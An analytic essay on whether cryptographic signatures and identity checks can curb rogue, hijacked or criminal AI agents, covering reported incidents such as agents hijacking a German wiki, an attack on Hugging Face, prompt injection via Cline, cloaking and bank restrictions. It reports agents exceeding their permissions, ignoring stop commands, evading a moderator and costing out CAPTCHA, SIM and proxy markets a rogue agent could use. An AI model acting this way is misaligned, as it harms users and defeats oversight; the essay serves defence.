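Some keys are easy to steal. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) described the risks of OpenClaw, a free agent program that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, files and chat apps. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. Anyone who opened a misconfigured one could read every credential the agent used, including signing keys. If an agent like this signed its web requests, it would probably keep the key for those requests in the same place. Large operators can guard their keys better, but those keys are also worth more to a thief. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging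 Face attack found that the company's rogue agents had used credentials that other organisations had left exposed in public.

Getting a new key is even easier under Web Bot Auth, since anyone with a web address can publish one. A new key has no reputation, but a patient agent could build one. Suppose a shop trusts a new operator after 300 harmless visits, each costing the agent 2 cents, and a web address costs $10. The agent spends $16, commits a $200 fraud and starts again under another address. If the shop limits a new operator's orders to $15 in total, the agent loses $1 each time. But that limit also stops an honest newcomer's agent from buying a washing machine.

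Visa's scheme is harder to enter because Visa has to approve each agent. A rogue agent would need either an approved company to act for it or an account from someone who has passed the checks.

Cryptographic keys could slow a rogue population down. If a thousand copies share one stolen key, websites can shut them all out by rejecting it, although some may keep accepting it for a day. If each copy registers its own address instead, the population spends $10,000 and websites have to find the addresses one by one. But a copy can avoid both limits by leaving out the signature and using an ordinary browser, as a person would.

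### When a company's own agent misbehaves

An allowlist of large AI companies would probably have admitted the agents that used the German wiki as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents access to the web, so they had no need to disguise where they came from. If OpenAI had signed their requests with the same key as its public products, every unwanted edit would have had a valid signature.

OpenAI could have given agents in training a separate key, which cautious websites could have refused. That would be a sensible rule for all AI companies, but it wouldn't help with a fault that first appears in a finished product, because that product would already have the company's trusted key.

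In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the agents took over an insecure application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and attacked Hugging Face from there. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed these events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, and he describes this computer as the base for the agents' whole campaign. Requests from it would not normally have had OpenAI's signature, so an allowlist based on signatures would have treated the agents as unknown visitors.

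Requiring cryptographic proof might have kept the attackers out of an online shop that refused all unknown programs. Hugging Face could hardly refuse them, because programmers use their own scripts to download models and data from it. The attackers also used stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (2026). Checking signatures on visitors' requests doesn't protect a company whose internal systems accept a stolen login.

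An agent can also overstep on a much smaller scale. Krebs on Security reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk and ignored her messages telling it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, so she ran to the computer hosting it. The agent was hers and she had given it access to her inbox, so every deletion could have carried a valid signature. Letting the agent read and sort email but not delete it would have prevented the damage.

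### When a stranger hijacks an honest agent

A hijacked agent still has its cryptographic key and its login. Security researchers have found attempts to hijack agents through prompt injection on real websites.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) reports on web pages with hidden instructions for AI systems. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. Some of the pages were meant to make an agent send money, delete data or reveal private information. Another advertised glasses with a fake discount and contained text meant to convince an AI reviewer that the ad had already been approved. Earlier examples were mostly milder, such as job applicants hiding "hire me" messages in their CVs.

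These findings show that people are attempting serious attacks, but not how often they succeed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled an AI advertisement reviewer in actual use. It ranked the attacks by what the attacker wanted, partly because it had little information about which ones worked.

At least one attack has succeeded on a large scale. In January 2026 somebody planted an instruction in a problem report sent to the developers of Cline, an AI programming assistant. An AI tool that sorted these reports treated the text as a command. The attacker then exploited other weaknesses to make an official update of Cline install OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The security company grith.ai, quoted by Krebs on Security, compared this to a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its authority because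 somebody without that authority has tricked it. Developers who used Cline had trusted it to act for them, and it passed that authority to an agent they had not chosen.

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October also involved an AI tool. According to the company's account, summarised by Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the attackers got into one engineer's computer in June and another's in September, the second through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used the second computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals.

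Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI was new but the rest of the attack used familiar methods. "None of it required a model," he said. The theft shows that attackers can use AI tools a company already trusts, but not that hijacked agents can empty an exchange by themselves, since it is unclear whether the tool was a full agent or how much the attackers needed it.

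Binance says the thieves never obtained the private keys to its wallets, but took the money through its own signing service. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) argues from the case that successful authentication does not guarantee that the work is legitimate. He recommends separating AI systems' permission to view information from permission to change it, and permission to write messages from permission to send them. An agent allowed only to read documents and write summaries then can't send customer records to a stranger, even if a planted instruction fools it.

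### Criminals' agents

A criminal whose agent works as intended can register a web address and sign requests like anyone else. If the criminal uses a well-known company's agent, the requests may have that company's signature, which could lead investigators to the customer's account. The criminal can avoid this by using AI only to plan the attack and write programs to carry it out, then running them on a rented computer.

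Krebs on Security reports that Amazon's cloud division described a similar case in February. A Russian-speaking hacker with limited skills broke into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries with help from several commercial AI services, which he used to write tools and plan attacks. A signature scheme for web agents would not have covered tools that he ran himself.

When this hacker met stronger defences, he moved on to easier targets. If large shops start to require signatures, criminals may likewise move to small shops that don't check them. The large shops would still benefit, but total crime would fall by less than the drop they recorded.

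### What a website can do once it knows the operator

The best argument for signatures is that they let a website trace an agent, limit its operator's activity and cut that operator off if necessary. The German wiki shows how useful this could be. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents started posting there on 24 May. A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began cleaning up what looked like spam. On 16 June activity rose sharply, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. The agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

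*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nobody detected the agents until late August. The moderator had seen the edits but didn't know what was making them. A signature could have identified the operator on 2 June, two weeks before the worst of the activity, and a contact address published with the key would have given the moderator somewhere to complain. But an abandoned wiki is one of the sites least likely to have software that checks signatures.

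Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it when its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI agent system on 16 July. According to Willison, OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when it asked for some Hugging Face credentials to be cancelled and learned that the attackers had already used them. OpenAI publicly confirmed its role the next day (Fortune, 2026). Signatures probably wouldn't have identified OpenAI sooner, since the attack came from a computer at Modal. They might even have pointed to an innocent company if the agents had found its signing key there.

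A website can also use the operator's identity to limit how much its agents do. During its busiest week, the wiki received about 13,000 edits, or one about every 47 seconds. A limit of 100 edits a day for each operator would have allowed only 700 that week, even if the agents kept changing network addresses. A wiki can easily set such a low limit, but a shop that expects 50,000 customers a day from one AI company can't. The shop would also need to limit each customer or each running agent, and Web Bot Auth identifies neither.

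If limits fail, the website can cut off the operator. This is quicker than hunting for thousands of separate agents, but it shuts out every honest customer who uses that operator. At the earlier figures of $2 gained from an honest visit and $200 lost to a rogue one, a shop that gets 100,000 visits from a large operator, 50 of them rogue, still gains $189,900 and has little reason to block it. If a small operator sends 100 visits and two are rogue, the shop loses $204 and would block it. The threat of being blocked therefore works better against small operators, even though a large one may do more harm in total.

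Cutting off access also can't undo what an agent has already done. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance withdrew the affected engineers' credentials after the theft. It had taken similar steps after detecting the first infected computer in June, but by then the attackers had learned about the engineer's colleagues, and they targeted one of them. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, mostly by tracing the money after the theft.

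Victims can put legal pressure on an operator they can identify. California was able to sue OpenAI because everyone knew by then whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Lee adds that under South Korean law, a company remains responsible for protecting personal data when it uses an outside supplier's AI. He advises companies to agree with suppliers in advance on how soon they must report an incident, what records they must provide and how to share the cost. This gives suppliers a reason to watch their agents closely, as long as they have money to lose and a court can reach them.

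### Visitors that don't sign their requests

A signature requirement works only if the website limits what unsigned visitors can do. Otherwise, a rogue agent will not sign. An honest agent that signs may still gain a reputation, but the website is no safer.

Refusing every unsigned visitor would shut out people too, so a website still has to work out which unsigned visitors are agents, using clues from mouse movements, browsers and network addresses. If a hundred rogue agents drop their signatures and the website's filter catches eighty, the other twenty get in however strong the cryptography is.

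Websites can avoid part of this problem by requiring proof only for risky actions. A wiki could let anyone read its pages but require a signature or a human's account to edit them. This is better than guarding the whole site, but an agent using a person's account would still pass the check.

It is especially easy for an agent in a customer's own browser to pass as the customer. If the agent doesn't identify itself, a site that refuses it may also be refusing the customer. The unwanted copies of OpenClaw had a similar advantage because they were on real people's computers. Even if an agent on a home computer signs its requests, malware on that computer may be able to steal the key or use the agent.

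### Showing agents a different page

Signing can also make an honest agent easier to attack, because a website that recognises an agent can show it a different page from the one people see, which is called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a criminal could use cloaking to hide malicious instructions. The customer, and possibly a security company's crawler, would see an ordinary page, so the attack could go unnoticed.

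Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, built a small website with instructions for programmers. The site showed people the normal page but asked agents to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. He tested a programming agent called Cursor with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the attack worked with all three. A simple demonstration on one site with 2025 models doesn't show how often the attack would work on current agents.

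His suggested defences include making agents vary their browser characteristics to blend in with people, but a shop trying to identify honest agents wants them to be recognisable. For now, signing may not add much risk, because Wang and colleagues could already tell agents from people almost perfectly by their behaviour. Signing will add more risk if agents get better at imitating people. A signature also reveals which company's agent is visiting, so an attacker could tailor a page to that company's models.

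Agents could reduce the risk by signing only where they need to, such as at a shop's checkout, and reading unfamiliar pages without a signature. This wouldn't work if most websites refused unsigned agents. Zychlinski also suggests protecting the agent without hiding it, by splitting it in two. One part has few permissions. It reads the page and passes only structured facts, such as a product's price, to the part that plans.

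### How much would it help against each kind of agent?

Signatures would probably help most against agents with no operator, as long as getting approval costs more than buying a web address and websites can spot unsigned agents reasonably well. Signatures would make a rogue population more expensive to run, but probably wouldn't eliminate it while some websites stayed open to unsigned visitors.

Cryptographic signatures usually wouldn't prevent the first incident involving a company's own agents, but they could let a moderator contact the right company within hours, instead of leaving researchers to identify it months later. That is a good enough reason for AI companies to sign their agents' requests, including those from agents in training.

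A shop worried about hijacked agents should spend its money on narrow permissions and on asking customers to approve payments, because a signature reveals almost nothing about whether an agent has been hijacked. How much signatures help against criminals' own agents depends mainly on how hard it is to get an approved identity. Careful criminals can sign under a disposable name or not sign at all, though a careless one who uses a well-known agent may leave a useful trail.

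## How cheaply can identity checks be bought off?

Many identity checks cost less than a dollar to get past, and some cost a fraction of a cent. An agent that wants to pass as a person may have to solve a CAPTCHA, confirm a phone number and connect from an IP address that appears to belong to a home. Sellers offer ways past all three checks in bulk, and researchers have published their prices. A check that is cheap to get past can still be worth having, because many kinds of abuse earn very little from each account.

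### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

*Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko et al., 2010) tested eight services that solve CAPTCHAs for money. The customer's software sends the picture to the service, a worker types the answer, and the service sends it back. Half of the answers arrived within 14 seconds. At seven of the eight services, 86% to 90% of the answers were right. Customers paid $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs, in advance.

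The workers earned little. In 2007, advertisements offered them as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved, but by 2010 the usual rate was 75 cents and some got 50 cents. Recruitment had moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers submitted CAPTCHAs that asked for the current time, and 78% of the usable answers matched the time zone that covers China. One service published the earnings of its 100 best-paid workers. Their average monthly earnings fell from $106 at the start of December 2009 to $47 one month later, after the service cut its bonuses.

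Human workers were cheaper than software at the time. If a program to solve one type of CAPTCHA cost $10,000 to write, it would have to give 20 million correct answers before it became cheaper than workers at 50 cents per thousand. Websites usually changed the puzzle long before that. The owner of one service told the researchers he had tried software and found it "a big waste of time".

AI has undermined this calculation, because a general model can attempt a new puzzle without anybody writing a program for it. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's free models passed more than nine in ten of their reCAPTCHA sessions. But services were still employing human solvers around 2021, when a security researcher took a job at one to see how it worked, as he describes in F5's *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver*.

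If someone designed a puzzle that AI models couldn't solve, attackers could still get past it by paying only for a person's time. When Motoyama and colleagues submitted an unfamiliar test that asked workers to find all the cats among twelve photographs, the most expensive service got 40% right over 12 days and improved during that time.

### Buying accounts

Other sellers register accounts and sell them ready to use. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account, and 90% of orders arrived within three days. The merchants had registered the accounts from network addresses in 164 countries, which made it hard for Twitter to block them by address.

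Accounts that had passed an extra check cost more. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 without one. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts for 10 cents each, or 45 cents to $1.50 with a confirmed phone number. The researchers could not test the Facebook accounts, so some of those offers may have been scams.

Merchants typically kept accounts for about a month before selling them, and one sold accounts that were nearly a year old. Age was a selling point because platforms need stronger evidence before they close an older account. Selling older accounts also weakens rules that make newcomers wait. The seven-day rule that stopped Tenner on Lemmy would not stop somebody who buys a month-old account.

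Twitter then tried to wipe out the merchants' stock. Each merchant's software left patterns in the accounts' names and in how it filled in the sign-up form, and the researchers used these to pick out several million suspicious accounts. They estimated that Twitter had disabled 95% of all the accounts the 27 merchants had registered. Of the roughly 14,000 accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended. Two weeks later, 54% of newly bought accounts were.

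List prices hardly changed after Twitter's purge of fake accounts, but working accounts briefly became much more expensive. At 4 cents per account, with no replacements for those that didn't work, a working account would have cost 40 cents just after the purge and about 9 cents two weeks later. Thomas and colleagues concluded that Twitter would have to catch fake accounts at registration to keep them expensive.

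### What a phone number costs

Most large platforms now send a code by text message to confirm a new account. Sellers get around this with SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards, receive the codes and sell them on. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index that tracks what sellers charge for a code on more than 500 platforms. These were some of the average prices in the year to July 2025:

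| Country | Price | Platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID requirements. WhatsApp and Telegram tie an account to a visible phone number, so a buyer who wants to look local needs a local number. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can pass unnoticed in another.

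A cheap verification code may also fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and refuse them, while numbers from physical SIM cards look like any other customer's.

One SIM card can confirm accounts on hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the card's cost by selling verification codes for the most popular platforms, and codes for the rest are extra profit. A small shop that adds a phone check may get little protection, because buyers of Facebook accounts have already paid for the card.

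National rules have a similar weakness, because if a platform accepts numbers from any country, buyers can use numbers from the cheapest one. Japan's rules therefore help mainly where a Japanese number is required. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, sellers withdrew Russian numbers by September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the index should show whether it raises the price of British numbers.

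### Renting somebody's home connection

A residential proxy is a device in a home, such as a phone or a television box, that passes on a stranger's traffic. The traffic then seems to websites to come from that household. For *Resident Evil*, Mi, Feng and colleagues (2019) bought access to five residential proxy networks in 2017 and sent 62 million requests through them to their own servers. The requests arrived from 6.18 million addresses in 238 countries and regions. The researchers judged about 95% of the addresses to be residential, and only 2.2% appeared on public blacklists. By comparison, the blocklist tested against the Storm botnet in 2008 caught 81% of its computers. This suggests that residential proxies are much harder to spot, although the studies looked at different lists and kinds of traffic.

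The sellers said that householders had volunteered to take part. Mi and colleagues found that none of the five networks relied entirely on consent, and identified more than 237,000 connected devices, such as cameras and routers, that intruders had probably taken over. One seller accepted Bitcoin and did not check customers' backgrounds, but it routed their traffic through a larger seller's network, so customers could avoid the larger seller's scrutiny by buying from the reseller.

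On 28 January 2026 Google moved against IPIDEA, one of the largest of these networks. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reported that Google had acted to remove the network's domains. IPIDEA paid app developers, usually per download, to include its code in their apps, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. The network company Lumen could see about 8.5 million of IPIDEA's devices on an average day before the action and about 5 million afterwards. Early estimates put the loss at 40%.

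Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites* reports that IPIDEA was working again within hours of Google's action. The number of devices stayed about 25% lower for months, and traffic fell by about a third, but by early July the network was larger than before.

IPIDEA could recover partly because these networks share devices. iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* cites data showing that 46% of residential proxy addresses belong to more than one seller's pool. When Google (2026) acted against a second large network in July, it said operators who lose their own devices start buying capacity from competitors. It concluded that it would have to target several connected networks to do lasting damage.

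Losing access to home internet connections, even temporarily, can make attackers easier to recognise. According to Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses*, home traffic with characteristics linked to IPIDEA fell by 46% between December and February, while similar traffic from data centres increased. Websites can block data-centre traffic with less risk of turning away home users.

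People can lose access to online services because strangers have used their home internet connection. Google warns that their own ordinary traffic may be treated as suspicious, or that their service providers may block it. A shop that distrusts a customer's IP address could likewise refuse the legitimate shopping agent on her laptop because a fraudster has been using her television box.

### When does a false identity pay?

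Motoyama and colleagues argued that a website should treat a CAPTCHA as a cost to the attacker. They used an estimate that each spam message earned about a thousandth of a cent. If a solved CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent, a new email account pays for itself after about 100 messages. If the email provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money. The researchers warned that the numbers were rough, but the same reasoning applies to any false identity.

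Let r be the income an identity brings in per day, T the number of days before the website bans it, and P its price. Buying it pays as long as

rT > P

For example, at the average American price of 26 cents for a phone verification, an account that earns 5 cents a day breaks even after 5.2 days. If it lasts ten days, it brings in 50 cents, a profit of 24 cents.

The website can also delay payouts. If it holds all earnings for D days and keeps whatever it still holds when it bans the account, the buyer receives only what the account earned more than D days before the ban. As long as D is shorter than T, the condition becomes

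r(T − D) > P

Each of the following changes turns the profit in the example into a loss:

| Change | Income received | Cost of a working identity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 cents | 26 cents | Gain of 24 cents |
| Price rises to the Japanese average | 50 cents | $4.93 | Loss of $4.43 |
| Website bans the account after 5 days | 25 cents | 26 cents | Loss of 1 cent |
| Website holds earnings for 7 days | 15 cents | 26 cents | Loss of 11 cents |
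| Only 21% of purchases work | 50 cents | $1.24 | Loss of 74 cents |

The example assumes that every account lasts exactly ten days. In practice, some last much longer and pay out despite the seven-day hold. If the daily risk of a ban is constant and accounts last ten days on average, the average account earns about 25 cents under the hold instead of 15, still slightly less than the price.

Home connections add a running cost. Mi and colleagues paid up to $25 per gigabyte in 2017. At that price, one megabyte a day would cost 2.5 cents and halve the account's daily income. Lumen says prices at the large networks are now extremely low, so this cost probably matters less than it did.

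Delaying payouts works only if the money passes through the website. A marketplace can hold a new seller's earnings for a week, but a forum can't hold what a spammer earns from a shop elsewhere. The delay also hurts honest newcomers, who may need that money to buy more stock. Banning abusers earlier would hurt these newcomers less than delaying payouts if the website can detect abuse accurately, but more if it can't.

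These measures do much less against a large fraud. If a fraudster can use an account to steal $200, even the Japanese price of $4.93 is worth paying as long as more than about one attempt in forty succeeds. A shop can make its phone check several times more expensive to pass and still lose money to these fraudsters. It would do better to limit how much a new account can order, and it might limit a new operator's agents in the same way.

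### A criminal's purchases and a rogue agent's

These markets were built for criminals and spammers, but a rogue agent could also use them to hire people for tasks it can't do itself. CAPTCHA-solving services already take orders from software, and the workers never meet the customer. It is still conjecture that a rogue population would pay to get past identity checks, since the rogue agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials instead.

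Some sellers vet their customers, but not very well. Two of the services Motoyama and colleagues tried required an invitation code, and one of those also asked visitors to name the Russian prime minister in Cyrillic, which an AI model could easily do. Another service phoned to ask whether the customer had opened an account, and accepted a "yes" from someone whose voice plainly didn't match the name on the account.

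A rogue agent also needs money to buy CAPTCHA solutions or phone verifications, but the sums are small. Tenner's rules forbade it to get around identity checks, but its $4.75 would have bought 4,000 CAPTCHA solutions at the lowest price in 2010, or 18 American phone verifications at the 2025 average. It would not have bought one phone verification at the Japanese average.

A criminal can pay with a friend's bank card or with cash from another crime, but an agent without an identity of its own would probably depend on stolen payment details or cryptocurrency. Two of the five proxy sellers in Mi and colleagues' study took Bitcoin, and the other three took PayPal. Lumen treats accepting only cryptocurrency as one sign of a malicious proxy service, so the sellers that suit a rogue agent best may also be the ones investigators watch most closely.

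Merchants can cheat both criminals and agents who buy accounts. Eight of the merchants Thomas and colleagues dealt with tried to sell them duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell them the same 1,000 accounts three times. A criminal who loses $40 this way can try another merchant, but an agent that had only $40 might not be able to.

A criminal can leave an account unused for a month at no expense, but an agent that supports itself has to pay for computing the whole time. One system that Qu and colleagues describe costs a dollar an hour to run, or $24 a day. The account in the example makes an average profit of 2.4 cents a day, so an agent with that running cost would need 1,000 of them working at once to keep a single copy running. It would have to buy them for $260 and replace them every ten days. If the websites held earnings for a week, it would also need $168 for computing before the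 first payment arrived.

A rogue agent that commits larger frauds would need far fewer accounts. It also has no fear of prison, a fear that may lead some human criminals to quit before they are caught. But it has to receive the money somewhere, and many marketplaces pay sellers into a bank account. Opening one usually takes more than a code sent to a rented SIM card.

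## Why might banks and payment networks refuse agents altogether?

A bank may refuse agents because one bad payment can cost it more than it earns from thousands of good ones. Banks have reasoned this way about other customers for years. The law requires them to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and a bank that fails to do so can be fined heavily. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion, partly because Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. After penalties like this, many banks began "de-risking", which means they stopped serving whole classes of customers, such as money-transfer firms, instead of judging each one.

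### Why banks don't just remove the bad customers

Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from each of 100 money-transfer firms, or $2 million in total. Each firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of involving the bank in a scandal that costs it $50 million. The expected cost is $5 million a year, so on average the bank loses money by keeping the firms as customers. A shop loses money in the same way when too many of its agent visits are rogue.

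If a thorough review to identify dangerous firms costs $25,000 per firm, the bank would spend more on the review than it earns from the firm, so it would drop the honest firms too, even if the review were perfectly accurate. The same review is easily worth its cost for a large company that pays the bank $2 million a year.

The US Treasury's 2023 *De-risking Strategy* similarly found that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions, and that the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules strongly affected it. Banks also worried about their reputations and were unsure what regulators expected. The customers most often affected were small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous countries, and foreign banks that made few transactions.

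### Who lost service, and where the money went

A small Caribbean bank usually needs an account at a larger bank, called a correspondent, to send dollars abroad. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. The drop was larger in countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money, so banks were considering risk to some extent, at least country by country. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of banking authorities and three quarters of large international banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships.

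The World Bank also surveyed money-transfer firms that year and found that 28% of the firms, and 45% of the shops and other businesses that collected money for them, could no longer get banking services. Firms that had lost their accounts may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported on interviews with 12 firms that sent money to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All 12 had lost bank accounts or faced restrictions in the previous ten years, and nine had turned to channels outside the banking system, such as cash couriers. Much of the money still reached families, but cash is much harder for investigators to trace than a bank transfer.

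### Operation Choke Point

Banks may also drop customers because they think the government wants them to. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that let fraudulent merchants take money from people's accounts. The department sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment companies. Four Oaks, a small bank in North Carolina, agreed to pay $1.2 million.

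Critics in Congress accused officials of using the banks' fear to cut off legal businesses they disliked, mainly payday lenders, which offer small, expensive short-term loans. They pointed to a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) list of "high-risk" merchants, on which the bank regulator had put payday loans and firearms alongside scams. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. Defenders said the operation pursued banks that had ignored plain signs of fraud. The FDIC's inspector general later judged the agency's part in the operation inconsequential, but found that some FDIC staff had given banks reason to think the agency disapproved of payday lending. The Justice Department said in 2017 that the operation was over.

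The two sides never agreed on how many honest businesses lost accounts because of it. But a bank that earns little from a customer may close the account once a regulator asks about it, without waiting for an order.

### What the banks said in October 2026

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced on 13 October that the bank would not let in just any outside agent. "You don't want rogue agents," he told investors (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). The bank objects particularly to agents that log in with a customer's password, because they could empty the account. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, called this approach insecure and said JPMorgan blocks some of the services that rely on it.

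Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab took much the same position within a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. Bank of America said it would limit outside agents' access until it had worked out who was liable for the payments they authorised, and that a human should approve money leaving an account.

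*Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) gives one of the few figures, quoting chief executive Rick Wurster as saying that Schwab blocks a particular agent 30, 40 or 50 times a week. That is a tiny number for a firm of Schwab's size, and Wurster took it as a sign that few clients wanted to hand over their logins. But PYMNTS found that 37% of heavy AI users already treated AI as their main tool for managing money. Wurster's interpretation and the PYMNTS finding could both be right, since heavy AI users are a minority and many may only ask AI for advice.

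Wurster called the agents he was blocking "rogue", but he was describing agents that log in for clients, and many of them were probably doing what the client had asked. They had the client's permission but not Schwab's, so most would count as legitimate if clients had been free to let agents log in for them.

### Were agents acting on their own in customers' accounts?

On 22 October, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that major American banks had detected unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent her login, against the bank's rules. Some agents had phoned or otherwise contacted call centres, or appeared to take actions the customer had not asked for. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue and got into the account by itself.

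The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no count of incidents or losses. EconoTimes said that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as trying to contain the risk, but did not say that each had found agents in its accounts. Her sources said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, while its spokesperson told her that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both statements could be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution. The report described Wells Fargo as worried but did not say that it had announced a block.

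In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said that many cases were simply customers giving passwords to agents their bank had not vetted, but that her reporting had also found other kinds. Even an action that looks independent might be a clumsy attempt to follow the customer's instruction, and the bank usually can't see what that instruction was.

The best evidence that the Hugging Face break-in changed banks' behaviour concerns their own agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported in November that several large and mid-sized banks had restricted these agents in response to the incidents. They were limiting how long an agent could work, keeping passwords out of its reach and preparing to keep operating if they had to shut it down. One source said the break-in had made banks more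 reluctant to adopt the latest models. The same banks had already been blocking customers' agents.

### Cheap deposits

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents away from customers' money. Many people leave savings in a current account that pays almost nothing, and an agent could move the money whenever it found a better rate. A customer with $10,000 earns about $10 a year at the average American rate of 0.1%, but would earn $400 at 4%.

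The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, estimates that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

This is an extreme case, because it assumes that every customer's agent acts. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear completely overblown, according to 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). He argued that better rates have existed for years and that anyone who wants one can switch online in minutes. But most people haven't switched, and an agent that does the work for them removes one of the main reasons. JPMorgan is also building a tool of its own, Smart Cash, to move customers' idle money. If agents became the usual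 way to bank, customers might stop opening their bank's app at all, a risk that a consultant described in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*

This motive is hard to separate from security, as it was with Amazon. A bank worried only about fraud would probably still block password sharing, but it might be more willing to let an agent move money between two accounts in the same customer's name, where a thief has less to gain. How a bank treats such transfers would therefore be a fair test of its motive.

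### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong?

In October Bank of America emailed customers asking them not to give their passwords to AI agents. The bank told them that those who did were "responsible for activity resulting from that access" (quoted in Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). Keverenge adds that the warning does not override federal protection against unauthorised transfers.

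The value of that protection depends on what went wrong. Suppose a customer tells her agent to pay a $300 electricity bill, and it sends $3,000 by mistake. Under Regulation E, the American rules for electronic transfers, a customer who gives someone access to her account is normally liable when that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Regulators wrote the rule with relatives and colleagues in mind, so it is unclear how it applies to software. A court might instead follow the reasoning in the Perplexity case and treat the agent as the customer's tool. Either way, she would probably bear the loss unless the company that runs the agent agreed to repay her.

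Now suppose a stranger hijacks the agent with a planted instruction and makes it send him the $3,000. The customer never gave the stranger access, so she has a much better argument that the transfer was unauthorised and that the bank must refund most of it. The bank would then be paying for a weakness in software it did not choose and could not inspect. It would also have to work out which of the two cases had happened, although its records might look identical in both.

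Banks have had a similar argument over Zelle, an instant transfer service. Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes how fraudsters tricked people into sending money themselves, which led to years of disputes between customers, banks and regulators about who should pay. The commentary adds that banks designed their fraud controls assuming a person was behind every session.

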